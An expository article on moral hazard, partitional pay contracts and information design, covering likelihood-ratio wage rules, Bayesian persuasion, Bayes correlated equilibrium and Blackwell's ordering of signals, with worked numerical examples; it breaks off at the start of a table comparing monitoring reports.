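# Information design and partitional contracts: paying for effort with coarse performance signals

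## What problem does hidden effort create for someone who pays for work?

Economists call it moral hazard when one party, the principal, pays another, the agent, for work whose result depends on burdensome effort that the principal cannot see. The principal and agent might be an employer and an employee, a client and a lawyer, or an insurer and a driver it covers. Because effort is a burden, the agent will make it only if pay depends on something that effort affects, such as sales figures, recordings of customer calls, or how long a repaired machine runs before it breaks down. These records are the performance data. Luck affects them too, so the principal can never be certain from them whether the agent worked.

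The principal often has some choice about how to use the data. They can let pay vary with the full record, or they can sort all possible records into a few categories, such as satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and attach one wage to each. This sorting is called a partition, and a partition with its wages is a partitional contract. Information design is the wider theory of choosing what people observe. Both build on an older theory of pay under hidden effort, which dates mostly from the 1970s.

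### The order of moves and the constraints

*Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology* (Li and Yang, 2018) sets out the model in five steps. The principal commits to a partition and a wage for each category. The agent privately chooses high or low effort. Performance data are then generated at random, with probabilities that depend on the agent's effort. The monitoring system assigns the data to a category, and the principal pays the corresponding wage. Many versions also let the agent refuse the contract near the start and take an outside option instead.

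The principal is risk neutral, so she cares only about the average wage bill. The agent is risk averse. A wage w gives the agent utility u(w), which rises with w, but each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before, so the agent prefers a sure 50 to an even chance of 0 or 100. High effort reduces the agent's utility by c, and low effort does not reduce it. A flat wage is enough to obtain low effort, so the interesting case is when the principal wants high effort and looks for the cheapest contract that induces it.

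P₁(A) is the probability of category A under high effort, and P₀(A) is its probability under low effort. The contract has to meet up to three conditions.

- The incentive constraint: the agent does at least as well by working as by shirking, or Σ P₁(A)u(w(A)) − c ≥ Σ P₀(A)u(w(A)).
- The participation constraint: the agent does at least as well by accepting as by refusing, or Σ P₁(A)u(w(A)) − c ≥ U, where U is the utility of the outside option.
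- Limited liability: the wage cannot fall below a floor, here w(A) ≥ 0 for every category.

If the principal could see effort and write it into the contract, she would pay a flat wage w on condition that the agent worked, set just high enough that u(w) = U + c. That wage is the first-best cost, the benchmark for everything that follows.

### Pay follows evidence of effort

The likelihood ratio of a piece of data, p₀/p₁, is its probability under low effort divided by its probability under high effort. Li and Yang subtract this ratio from one to get the z-value, z = 1 − p₀/p₁. The z-value is zero for data that are equally likely under both effort levels, positive for data more likely under high effort, and negative for data more likely under low effort. It cannot exceed 1 but has no lower limit. A category's z-value is the average over the data in it. The incentive constraint then shortens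 to Σ P₁(A)u(w(A))z(A) ≥ c, so the utility from the wage in a category counts towards incentives in proportion to the category's z-value.

Suppose an agent trying to win a client succeeds with probability 0.8 under high effort and 0.4 under low effort. Let u(w) = √w, c = 4 and U = 0, with a wage floor of zero. A win has a z-value of 1 − 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and a loss has a z-value of 1 − 0.6/0.2 = −2. Paying for a loss would cost money and weaken incentives, so the wage after a loss is zero. The incentive constraint then requires 0.8 × 0.5 × √w = 4, which gives a wage of 100 for a win and an average wage bill of 80.

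If the client's business doubles in value to the principal, the wages don't change, because the value of output affects only whether high effort is worth paying for. Suppose instead that the value stays the same but a lazy agent wins with probability 0.6. A win is then weaker evidence of effort, and its z-value drops to 0.25. To get the same effort, the principal must raise the wage for a win to 400, which raises the average wage bill to 320.

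With more than two outcomes, pay can even fall as output rises. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), explains how this happens when results depend on good and bad times as well as on effort. Suppose an agent makes one or two sales in a bad market and three or four in a good one, that the two markets are equally likely, and that effort raises the chance of the better result within each market from 0.2 to 0.8. Two sales then have a z-value of 0.75 and three sales have a z-value of −3. With the same utility, cost and floor as before, the cheapest contract pays about 44 for two sales or four, and nothing for one or three. Three sales earn nothing because they are the worse result in a good market, which is more likely when the agent is idle. Holmström regards such reversals as empirically implausible. Theorists usually exclude them by assuming that higher output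 is always better evidence of effort, or by noting that an agent who can destroy output would reduce three sales to two.

### The wage rule

The same reasoning gives a formula for the wage in every category, once the partition is fixed. Raising the wage in a category by a small amount costs the principal that amount times P₁(A). It adds u′(w)z(A) times P₁(A) to the left side of the incentive constraint, where u′(w) is the utility of one more unit of money at wage w. Dividing the second by the first gives the incentive that one unit of expected money buys in that category: u′(w)z. In the cheapest contract this figure is the same in every category whose wage is above the floor, since otherwise the principal could move money from a category where it buys little to one where it buys more. Call the common figure 1/λ. Then, wherever the wage exceeds its floor,

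u′(w) = 1/(λz).

Categories with a z-value of zero or less pay the floor wage. The price of incentives, λ, is the rate at which the lowest possible wage bill rises with the cost of effort c. In the example with the client, u′(100) = 1/20 and z = 0.5, so λ = 40. Raising the cost of effort by 0.1 would therefore add about 4 to the average bill of 80. For square-root utility, the rule becomes w = (λz/2)², so within one contract a category with twice the z-value of another has four times the wage.

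When the agent's outside option is good enough for the participation constraint to matter, and the floor is low enough that it doesn't matter, the rule gains a second term. Holmström writes it in a form equivalent to 1/u′(w) = ν + λz, where ν is the price of raising the agent's overall utility. The agent receives a base wage when z is zero, a bonus on top of it when the evidence is good, and a deduction when the evidence is bad. Stronger evidence means a larger bonus or deduction. The scheme looks like a statistical test of whether the agent worked. Holmström finds this surprising because the principal in the model already knows that the agent worked, since she designed the contract to bring that about.

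### What the principal pays for: risk and rent

In the example, the first-best cost is 16, because a payment of 16 gives the worker a utility of √16 = 4, which covers the cost of effort. The actual payment averages 80, and the difference has two causes.

Hidden effort makes the principal pay more for two reasons. The first is risk. The agent receives 100 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, which gives an average utility of 8. A sure wage of 64 would give the same utility, but the principal pays 80 on average, so risk adds 16. The second is rent, meaning pay beyond what the agent needs in order to accept. The agent would accept a sure wage of 16, so the other 48 of the 64 is rent. It arises because the floor prevents the principal from charging the agent for a loss. An agent who shirks still wins 100 with probability 0.4, which gives an average utility of 4. Working has to give at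 least as much utility after subtracting the cost of effort.

A better outside option can eliminate the agent's rent while the cost of risk remains. If the option's value U rises from 0 to 6, the cheapest contract pays 144 for a win and 4 for a loss. It costs 116 on average, 16 more than the first-best cost of 100, and the whole difference is the cost of risk. The price of incentives λ falls from 40 to 8, because the principal can now widen the difference in pay by lowering the pay for a loss as well as raising the pay for a win. *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (2026), which applies the model to the control of engineered systems, finds the same division. With a wage floor, only the incentive constraint binds. Without one, the participation constraint binds too, and the lower payment is generally negative, in effect a fine. *The Theory of Incentives I*, a textbook by Laffont and Martimort (2001),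 treats the trade-off between effort and rent separately from the one between effort and insurance.

If the agent were risk neutral and had no wage floor, both costs would disappear. The principal could let the agent keep all the output for a fixed fee, and the agent would then choose the right effort unprompted. *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information* (Harris and Raviv, 1979) proves that monitoring such an agent brings no gain. A wage floor rules out this contract because the agent would owe the fee even after a bad result.

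The principal can also respond to costly incentives by settling for less effort. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) gives the example of a repairman whose effort determines the average time a machine runs before it breaks down. In the numerical solution, if the principal can observe effort (the first-best case), the repairman's effort is 1 and he receives a flat 1/4. If effort is hidden, it falls to 1/2, and he receives (1/4 + x/2)² when the machine runs for time x.

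### Mirrlees's severe penalty

Hidden effort costs the principal nothing, even if the agent dislikes risk, when some result is impossible unless the agent misbehaves. The teaching notes *Moral Hazard* (1999) illustrate this with a theatre producer who may embezzle from investors. An honest show either loses 100 or earns 500, and a profit of exactly 100 can come only from a successful show with money missing. The investors can pay the producer 100 unless the profit is exactly 100, and threaten a severe punishment if it is. An honest producer always receives 100 and so bears no risk. The punishment need not be extreme, because with the utility function in the notes, cutting the wage to about 5.6 is enough.

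*The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (Mirrlees 1999, written in 1975) showed that something close to this is possible even when no result is conclusive. Suppose output follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and effort raises its mean from 0 to 1. The principal pays a fixed wage if output reaches a cut-off and imposes a penalty if it doesn't. The penalty must be large enough that the extra chance of suffering it after shirking outweighs the cost of effort. The fixed wage must compensate a hard-working agent for the small chance of being penalised through bad luck.

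| Cut-off | Chance of penalty with effort | Chance of penalty without effort | Penalty needed (multiples of c) | Compensation for bad luck (multiples of c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 7.4 | 0.167 |
| −2 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 47 | 0.063 |
| −3 | 0.003% | 0.13% | 759 | 0.024 |
| −4 | 0.00003% | 0.003% | 31,900 | 0.009 |

As the cut-off moves down, the penalty grows very large and the compensation shrinks towards nothing. The principal's cost therefore comes as close as she likes to the first-best cost, but never reaches it. This works because the likelihood ratio grows without limit in the lower tail of the normal distribution. Very bad results are rare whether or not the agent works, but they are far more likely if he shirks, so a penalty placed there almost never falls on an agent who worked. Theorists know the result as Mirrlees's "unpleasant theorem", a name that *Divide and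 Confer* (2025) repeats. Part of the unpleasantness is that the problem has no solution, since a lower cut-off and a harsher penalty would slightly improve any contract. The wage rule also fails, because ν + λz turns negative far enough down the tail, while 1/u′(w) is positive at any wage.

The argument depends on unlimited utility penalties, which a wage floor usually rules out. With square-root utility and a floor of zero, the worst the principal can do is withhold the whole wage, so a large penalty requires a large wage. With c = 4, a cut-off of −2 would need a wage of about 35,000, which nearly every working agent would collect, and a cut-off of −3 would need about 9 million. A cut-off of 1, the average output of an agent who works, is far cheaper. It needs a wage of about 137, which the principal pays half the time. The average payment is therefore about 69, still more than four times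 the first-best cost of 16. *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard* (Azevedo and Wolff, 2025) finds that, with normal output and logarithmic utility, a best contract also exists once wages have a floor, provided the agent's outside option is good enough.

### Fine-grained theory, coarse contracts

In that case, Azevedo and Wolff obtain a contract that pays nothing up to a certain output and then rises in a straight line, so every extra dollar of output above the threshold raises the wage. Effort in their model can take any value in a range, and the z-value is replaced by the score, which measures how strongly the data indicate slightly more effort. Holmstrom's repairman also earns a little more for every extra minute that the machine runs. We would expect this from the wage rule, because two records with different z-values earn different wages above the floor, and rich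 performance data contain many z-values.

Actual pay schemes are rarely so detailed. Li and Yang cite call centres where software rates each conversation as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and a scheme, described in a management survey, that gives each employee a red, amber, green or blue light. In 1979, Harris and Raviv called one coarse arrangement ubiquitous. Under it, an agent whose monitored conduct is acceptable is paid on an agreed schedule, and one whose conduct is unacceptable receives a fixed lower amount or loses the job. Holmstrom noted the same year that contracts often use a monitoring signal only to choose between two pay schedules, and suggested that such contracts are simpler to administer.

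Holmström later argued that the basic model gives the principal too much freedom. The agent chooses only a level of effort, while the principal can set a separate wage for every possible record. This explains why contracts in the theory are complicated, but not why real contracts are simple. Merging two categories never lowers the principal's wage bill, because she could have kept them separate and paid the same wage in both. If their z-values differ and both are positive, merging them raises it. Yet firms with detailed records of their employees' work still pay by a handful of grades, or by one bonus at one pass mark, so they must either be saving on something other than wages or losing very little.

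## What is information design?

A principal who sorts detailed records into a few grades is choosing an information structure, a rule that gives the probability of each signal for each effort the agent might make. Most work on information design studies how someone can influence what other people do by controlling what they learn, without paying them. A school does this when it reports only broad grades, as does a regulator when it decides how much to publish about a bank's health. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, brought this work into a single framework.

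Information design starts from a game in which payoffs depend on every player's action and on a state of the world, such as whether a market will grow. The players and the designer share a prior, meaning they assign the same initial probabilities to the states. The designer's only choice is a rule for how her messages will depend on the state, and she commits to it before the state arises. She cannot alter the payoffs or force anyone to act. Once the state arises, the players receive her messages, combine them with anything they already know, and choose their actions. The designer need not learn the state herself, just as a doctor who orders a test chooses how its result will depend on the patient's condition without knowing that condition.

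In mechanism design, an older theory, the designer takes the players' information as given and chooses the rules. An auctioneer can't change what the bidders know about the object, but decides how their bids determine who wins and who pays what. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes information design as the case where the rules stay fixed and the designer controls what the players know. Bergemann and Morris place both inside a more general problem, in which a designer may control some outcomes and some information. An employer who chooses both a monitoring system and a wage scheme faces this general problem, but pure information design is easier to learn from.

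### A government that wants a firm to invest

A firm must decide whether to invest. The state is good or bad with equal probability. If the firm invests, it earns x (between 0 and 1) in the good state and loses 1 in the bad state. If it doesn't invest, it earns nothing. The government wants the firm to invest whatever the state, and can commit to a rule for what to tell the firm about the state.

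Let x = 0.55, the value that Bergemann and Morris use in their graphs. A firm that learns nothing expects to lose 0.225 by investing, so it doesn't invest. A firm that learns the state invests whenever it is good, which is half the time. The government can do better than either by revealing part of what there is to know. Suppose it recommends investing with probability p_G in the good state and p_B in the bad state. The firm knows these probabilities. When it receives the recommendation, Bayes's rule tells it that the state is good with probability p_G/(p_G + p_B). Following the recommendation is worthwhile if

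x · p_G/(p_G + p_B) − p_B/(p_G + p_B) ≥ 0, or p_B ≤ x · p_G.

This condition is an obedience constraint, which means that the firm must want to do what the message recommends. The recommendation not to invest has its own constraint, 1 − p_B ≥ x(1 − p_G). Any rule that meets the first constraint also meets this one, because the firm would not invest without a message.

The government's best rule is therefore p_G = 1 and p_B = 0.55. It always recommends investing in the good state and does so 55% of the time in the bad state. A firm that receives the recommendation believes the state is good with probability 1/1.55, or about 0.645, and at that belief its expected gain from investing is zero. If the government recommended investing any more often in the bad state, the firm would ignore the recommendation.

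| Government's rule | p_B | p_G | Chance of investment | Firm's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal the state | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.275 |
| Best for the government | 0.55 | 1 | 0.775 | 0 |

The firm follows the government's advice but is, on average, no better off than if it had heard nothing. On a graph with p_B and p_G on the axes, the three rules are the corners of a triangle, and every rule the firm would obey lies inside the triangle or on its edge.

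### Why recommendations are enough

Real signals are seldom instructions, but a list of recommendations can produce any behaviour that a more complicated signal can. Suppose the government rates the market from A to E, and the firm invests after an A, a B or a C. The government could replace those three ratings with "invest" and the other two with "don't invest". Investing was worthwhile after each of the three ratings, so it is still worthwhile when the firm knows only that one of them occurred. The firm behaves as before in every state.

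By the same argument, the designer never gains by giving players more information than they will use. Each extra detail gives a player another opportunity to deviate from what the designer wants, which adds a constraint.

The general version allows for many players who may already hold information. Write θ for the state, ψ(θ) for its prior probability, t for the players' existing information and π(t|θ) for the probability of that information in each state. A decision rule σ(a|t,θ) gives the probability that the designer recommends the list of actions a, with one action for each player. The rule is obedient if, for every player i, whatever he already knows, and for every action aᵢ that the rule might recommend to him and every alternative aᵢ′,

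Σ [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) − uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ, θ)] σ(a|t,θ) π(t|θ) ψ(θ) ≥ 0.

The sum runs over what player i doesn't know: the state, the other players' information, and the actions a₋ᵢ that the designer recommends to them. Bergemann and Morris call a rule that meets all these conditions a Bayes correlated equilibrium. *The Core of Bayesian Persuasion* (2023) defines the same concept through the joint probabilities of actions and states, which must satisfy obedience and agree with the prior on the probabilities of the states. A designer who can tailor her messages to the state and to everything the players know can bring about any Bayes correlated equilibrium, but no other rule.

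The probabilities σ enter every condition linearly, so finding the best rule is a linear programme, which computers solve routinely. The analyst can first find the set of outcomes that information could bring about, which does not depend on the designer's aims, and then pick the outcome the designer likes best. In the investment example, this set is the triangle. A government that cared about the firm's profit would choose from the same triangle, picking the corner where the firm learns the state.

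### Persuasion as a picture

The investment example relabels one from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). Their problem has one sender and one receiver, and the receiver has no information of her own. In the example, a prosecutor (the sender) wants a judge (the receiver) to convict. Both initially believe that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and the judge convicts if her probability of guilt reaches 0.5. The prosecutor chooses an investigation (whom to subpoena, which tests to run) and must report its full result.

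A graph can show the prosecutor's payoff on the vertical axis against the judge's belief in guilt, from 0 to 1, on the horizontal axis. The payoff is 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal. The graph is flat at 0 until the belief reaches 0.5, where it jumps to 1 and stays there. Without an investigation, the judge's belief is 0.3, so the prosecutor's payoff is 0.

An investigation moves the judge's belief up or down depending on what it finds. Bayes's rule requires the possible beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, to average 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction, so every set of beliefs with the right average can be produced by some investigation. If the investigation leads to one of two beliefs, the prosecutor's average payoff is the height, directly above 0.3, of the straight line that joins the two corresponding points on the graph. He therefore wants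 the line that is highest there, which lies along a string stretched tightly over the graph from end to end. The string rises from the bottom left corner to the top of the jump, then runs level. It is the concave closure of the graph, and the method is called concavification.

The sloping part of the string has height 2μ at belief μ, so its height at 0.3 is 0.6. The prosecutor can therefore obtain a conviction with probability 0.6, although only 30% of defendants are guilty. The best investigation produces two beliefs, 0 and 0.5, which are the ends of the sloping part. These beliefs must average 0.3, so they occur with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. By Bayes's rule, incriminating evidence must turn up with probability 0.5 × 0.6/0.3 = 1 if the defendant is guilty and 0.5 × 0.6/0.7 = 3/7 if he is innocent. The judge knows that half of those convicted are innocent.

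We can solve the investment problem with the same picture. The jump comes at 0.645, the belief at which the firm is willing to invest. At the prior of 0.5, the string's height is 0.5/0.645 = 0.775, as before.

Concavification uses a graph of the sender's expected payoff against the receiver's belief. The sender gains from persuasion exactly when the graph's concave envelope, the lowest concave curve that never falls below it, is above the graph at the receiver's prior belief. If the graph is concave, the envelope coincides with it and it is best to reveal nothing. If the graph is convex, full disclosure is best. The graph is hard to draw with more than three states, and with several players it must also cover what each believes about the others' beliefs. Bergemann and Morris found linear programming more useful than concavification in their own work on pricing.

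All of this depends on commitment, because the judge would no longer trust a helpful result if the prosecutor could misreport it. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that letting the prosecutor withhold results would change nothing, provided that the judge knows which investigation he chose and can verify whatever he reports. They also argue that commitment is often realistic because of disclosure laws, the required advance registration of clinical trials, or an organisation's fixed procedures. One of their examples is the information that firms commit to seek for performance reviews. Without commitment, their solution still gives an upper limit on what a sender could gain by communicating.

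### Players who already know something

Suppose the firm has its own forecast, which is right with probability q in either state. If q = 0.6, the government can still get the firm to invest with probability 0.775, because it can adjust its advice to offset the forecast. The forecast alone could lead the firm to invest only if q were at least 0.645.

If q = 0.8, a firm with a good forecast invests without prompting, so the government needs to persuade only a firm with a bad one. When the government can see the forecast, it always recommends investing to a firm with a good one. To a firm with a bad forecast, it recommends investing with probability 1 in the good state and 0.1375 in the bad state. The overall chance of investment is 0.655. When the government can't see the forecast, its best rule uses a strong message, after which the firm invests whatever its forecast, and a weak message, after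 which the firm invests only if its forecast is good. It sends the strong message with probability 0.58 in the good state and 0.08 in the bad state. The chance of investment falls to 0.59, not far above the 0.5 it would be if the government said nothing.

The government could also ask the firm for its forecast and tailor the advice to the answer. Bergemann and Morris show that this brings no gain when there is one player with two actions and two states. Asking can help if the firm may also make a smaller investment. Without asking, the government has to state its advice for each forecast. The firm then learns more about the state than it would from the advice for its own forecast alone, and with a third action available it may use that knowledge to disobey.

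A designer generally has less influence over better-informed players. Bergemann and Morris prove that, with one player, one information source is more informative than another, in the standard statistical sense, if and only if the designer can steer a player who starts with the first source to fewer outcomes in every decision problem.

### Several players, public and private signals

Now suppose there are two firms without forecasts, and each earns an extra ε if both invest. The government wants to maximise the sum of their chances of investing, and doesn't care whether they invest together. In the good state it always recommends investing, so it only has to choose what to recommend in the bad state.

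If ε = 0.1, each firm is more willing to invest when it expects the other to invest. The government should then make one public recommendation to both, which can get them to invest in the bad state with probability (x + ε)/(1 − ε), or about 0.72. If ε = −0.1, perhaps because the firms would compete for the same customers, each prefers to invest alone. The government should then advise them privately and never recommend investment to both in the bad state. Each firm invests in that state with probability x + ε = 0.45, compared with 0.41 if the government had to give both the same advice.

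Bergemann and Morris state the formula x + ε for x above ½ and a negative ε no larger in size than x − ½, so x + ε is at least ½. But the formula is correct only when x + ε is at most ½, because two firms that each invest with a probability above ½ must sometimes invest together. With x = 0.55 and ε = −0.02, for example, the formula has each firm investing with probability 0.53 and the two never investing together, which is impossible. When x + ε is above ½, each firm instead invests in the bad state with probability x/(1 − 2ε), about 0.529 in this example, and both invest with probability 0.058. The conclusion that private advice is better still holds with this correction.

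A government may also care directly about whether the firms act together. If it wants at least one of them to invest, it can guarantee this when x is above ½ and ε is close to zero. It advises both firms to invest in the good state and only one, chosen by a coin toss, in the bad state. The signals must be private, because a firm advised to invest would know the state if it learned whether the other had received the same advice, and it would refuse to invest in the bad state.

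A further difficulty is that a game with several players can have more than one equilibrium. Suppose two firms are each deciding whether to invest. In a good state, which has probability 0.1, investing earns a firm 0.5 whatever the other does. Otherwise, it earns 0.5 if the other firm also invests and loses 1 if it doesn't. Only the first firm knows the state. If a designer wants investment and can count on the most favourable equilibrium, there is nothing to do, because each firm is willing to invest if it expects the other to. In the least favourable equilibrium, the first firm invests only in the good state and the second never invests.

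A designer who fears the bad equilibrium can still guarantee some investment by using a chain of private messages. One message makes the second firm think the good state likely enough, at just over two in three, that it invests. In some bad states the first firm learns that the second has probably received this message, so it invests too. Further messages extend the chain. Bergemann and Morris show that the designer can guarantee investment with a probability as close as she likes to 0.2, but no higher. The messages all lead to the same action, but merging them into a single message, "invest", would remove the guarantee. The second firm would then put the chance of the good state at only one half, which is too low for it to invest if the first firm invests only in the good state.

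Simple recommendations are enough only for a designer who can expect players to reach the equilibrium she prefers. Whitmeyer (2026) proves in *What it is to Obey* that, when players are uncertain about the state, a designer can safely restrict herself to recommendations in every game if and only if she judges each information structure by its best equilibrium for her. With a single agent, the issue arises only when the agent is indifferent between actions, and theorists usually assume that he then chooses the one the principal prefers.

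### Literal and metaphorical designers

On the literal reading of information design, a real person or body chooses what others will know and can commit to that choice. Bergemann and Morris put more weight on a metaphorical reading, in which there is no such person. An economist often knows the payoffs in a market but not what the participants knew when they acted. The outcomes that could have arisen under some possible information are the Bayes correlated equilibria. To find the highest or lowest value of a quantity across these outcomes, the economist solves the problem of an imaginary designer who wants to maximise or minimise it.

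Their example is a monopolist who may learn something about its customers and charge different groups different prices. Equal numbers of customers value a good at 1, 2 and 3, and it costs nothing to produce. A monopolist that can't tell them apart charges 2, sells to two thirds of them, and earns 4/3 per customer in the market. The customers' gains, meaning value minus price, average 1/3. The monopolist could instead learn which of three groups each customer belongs to:

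| Group | Share of market | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Prices that maximise profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Higher values | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2 or 3 |
| Middle value | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The monopolist earns 4/3 on average at any of the listed prices. If it charges the lowest listed price in each group, everyone buys and the customers' average gain doubles to 2/3. If it charges the highest, customers gain nothing. Other ways of grouping customers produce every division of the gains in between, and every division that gives the monopolist more than 4/3, up to the whole value of 2. Someone who knows only the demand for the good can therefore predict very little about who benefits from price discrimination. This conclusion holds even if nobody designed the groups.

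Both the literal and metaphorical readings of information design apply to pay. An employer who buys monitoring software is a designer in the literal sense. *Information Design in the Principal-Agent Problem* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2022) studies which combinations of profit for the principal and utility for the agent could arise under some signal of effort, if the principal always writes the best contract for that signal. This question also makes sense under the metaphorical reading.

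### How paying for effort differs from persuasion

The government sends its message to the firm because it wants to change what the firm does next. In a problem of moral hazard, the signal typically reaches the principal, and only after the agent has acted. It can't influence effort by informing the agent. The agent responds to the prospect of the signal, because he knows from the start how it will depend on his effort and what he will earn in each case. (A principal may also tell an agent how he is doing while he works, which is a separate choice.)

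Unlike a state of the world, effort also has no prior distribution. The defendant's probability of guilt is 0.3 whatever the prosecutor decides to investigate, but the agent chooses his effort, and his choice depends on the information structure. Babichenko and colleagues regard this as the crucial difference. It means that signals in an agency problem do not work by changing beliefs. As Holmström observed, the principal already knows that the agent worked, and she remains certain of it even after a result that is far more common among shirkers. The z-value of that result compares the effort the agent chose with effort he could have chosen instead.

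Commitment is harder to sustain for a principal than for a sender. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender who has seen the result of the best signal never wants to gather more information. But once the agent has worked, a principal would like to cancel the monitoring, because it costs money and cannot change what she believes about his effort. Georgiadis and Szentes (2020) point out in *Optimal Monitoring Design* that she must commit to acquire the information anyway, since an agent who expected her to cancel would not work.

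Persuasion and agency problems also differ in their use of money. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the sender can't pay the receiver or alter her payoffs in any other way, so the judge's threshold of 0.5 is fixed before the prosecutor starts. In an agency problem, the signal has no effect until the principal attaches wages to it, and she must choose the two together. Some problems combine persuasion with pay. In *Moral Hazard in Delegated Bayesian Persuasion* (2026), a principal wants to influence a receiver but has to pay someone else to gather the information, and can't observe how that person does it. Because she has to pay enough to motivate the investigator, the principal may settle for a different investigation from the one she would have run herself.

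Theorists disagree somewhat about how different persuasion and agency problems are. *Generalized Principal-Agency* (2022) sets up a principal-agent problem broad enough to include persuasion as a special case. *Principal-Agent Problem with Third Party* (2023) emphasises the differences, though not all of them make agency harder. For example, if a social planner designs the signal and the principal then writes the contract, the planner needs only signals with two values, however many actions the agent can choose from.

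The most important difference for choosing a partition is in the constraint. Obedience applies to each message separately. When the judge sees incriminating evidence, she needs to know only how likely guilt is given that evidence, however finely the investigation would have described other results. The agent instead decides once, before any signal arrives, by weighing all the wages he might receive, so his incentive constraint, Σ P₁(A)u(w(A))z(A) ≥ c, is a single sum over every category.

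For example, the agent who tries to win a client succeeds with probability 0.8 if he works and 0.4 if he shirks, and the cheapest contract pays 100 for a win. Suppose the records begin to show how close each loss was. An agent who works loses narrowly with probability 0.1 and clearly with probability 0.1, while for one who shirks the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.55. A narrow loss then has a z-value of 0.5, the same as a win. The cheapest contract now pays about 79 for either, and the average wage bill falls from 80 to 71. The wage for a win falls by about a fifth, although a win is exactly as good evidence of effort as before. This happens because the new information about losses lowers λ, the price of incentives, which applies to every outcome.

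Part of the geometry of persuasion carries over. Just as the judge's possible beliefs must average to the prior, the z-values of the categories, weighted by their probabilities under high effort, always average to zero. With wins and losses alone, 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0. But the principal can't just draw a graph and stretch a string over it, because the graph's height at each z-value depends on λ, and λ depends on the whole signal. Georgiadis and Szentes therefore fix λ, apply concavification, and then find a λ consistent with the resulting signal.

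## Does better information always make incentives cheaper?

In the last example, separating narrow losses from clear ones made incentives cheaper. Other details, such as the day of the week the client decided, would not have changed their cost.

### When a further signal has value

Suppose that pay already depends on output x, and the principal could also use a second signal, y. Write f(x, y; a) for the probability of the pair when the agent's effort is a. Holmstrom proved in 1979 that y has no value if and only if this probability splits into two factors,

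f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x; a).

Effort appears only in the factor h, which does not contain y, so once the principal knows x, she learns nothing more about effort from y. With two effort levels, the z-value of the pair therefore depends on x alone. If the probability does not split in this way, some contract that uses y makes both the principal and the agent strictly better off. This result, the informativeness principle, assumes that pay can vary freely with both signals and that the agent's best effort level under the old contract is unique and not at either end of the range.

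One half of the proof shows that an uninformative signal is worthless. If a contract uses such a signal, the agent's wage at any given x is a lottery whose odds he can't influence. The principal can replace the lottery with a sure wage that gives the agent the same average utility. This leaves his incentives unchanged and costs less, because he is risk averse.

If y is informative, then at some x it separates better evidence of effort from worse. The principal can pay slightly more after the better evidence and slightly less after the worse, keeping the average wage at that x the same. This strengthens the agent's incentive to work but also exposes him to more risk. For small changes in pay, the gain in incentives is proportional to the change, while the extra pay needed to compensate him for the risk is proportional to the square of the change. A small enough change is therefore worthwhile,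 however noisy y is.

For example, suppose a client who signs also recommends the agent with probability 0.6 if the agent worked and 0.5 if he didn't. A recommendation is weak evidence of effort, but it splits the z-value of a win, 0.5, into 0.583 with a recommendation and 0.375 without one. The cheapest contract now pays about 125 for a win with a recommendation and 52 without one, and the average wage bill falls from 80 to 76.8.

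In insurance, the severity of an accident can be a signal to ignore. Suppose a careful driver has an accident with probability 0.1 and a careless one with probability 0.2, and half of all accidents are serious in either case. Minor and serious accidents then both have a z-value of −1, so the insurer should charge the driver the same fixed deductible after either and pay for the rest of the damage. Charging more after a serious accident would expose the driver to extra risk without giving him any more reason to take care than a suitable flat deductible would.

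A signal can be valuable even if it is about something outside the agent's control. Holmstrom returns to the machine repairman example and adds a part that the repairman can't affect. If the principal can tell which part failed, she pays the repairman more when it wasn't one he maintains. When the two kinds of failure are equally common, knowing the cause halves the price of incentives at a given level of effort.

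### Garbling and Blackwell's order

The informativeness principle compares a signal with the same signal plus additional information. A principal choosing between two monitoring systems needs a broader comparison, which the statistician David Blackwell supplied in the early 1950s. Signal B is a garbling of signal A if someone who saw only A could produce B by adding noise or merging values. Blackwell proved that A is at least as useful as B in every decision problem if and only if B is a garbling of A.

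We can write an information structure as a matrix E, with a row for each state and a column for each signal. A structure E′ is a garbling of E if E′ = EG for some matrix G whose entries are non-negative and whose rows sum to one. If every entry of G is 0 or 1, the garbling only merges signals, as a coarser partition does.

Xia (2026), in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, gives an example with a project that can turn out "left" or "right". A worker who chooses effort a, between 0 and 1, bears a cost of a² and gets the right outcome with probability a. The firm wants a = 1. It can't see the outcome, but it can pay according to a report with four grades:

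| True outcome | Strong left | Weak left | Weak right | Strong right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Right | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The firm could merge the grades by direction, leaving a two-grade report that is correct 70% of the time. Or it could merge the two weak grades into "unclear", leaving a three-grade report that is unclear half the time and correct in 80% of the remaining cases. Both are garblings of the four-grade report, but neither is a garbling of the other.

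Grossman and Hart (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, showed that garbling a signal never lowers the cost of inducing a given effort, provided the agent's attitude to gambles over money doesn't depend on how hard he works. A principal with the finer signal can imitate any contract written on the garbled one by adding the noise herself and paying accordingly, so the agent faces the same odds of each wage at every level of effort. She can then replace each random wage with a sure wage that gives the agent equal utility, which costs no more and usually less. The argument holds for any number of effort levels, but the principal must be able to commit in advance to how she will use the extra detail, or to ignoring it.

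In the example, the worker chooses a = 1 if his average utility from pay is at least 2 higher when the true outcome is right than when it is left. With a wage floor of zero, the cheapest contracts cost the following on average:

| Report | Risk-neutral worker | Worker with utility √w | Risk-neutral worker, wage at most 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
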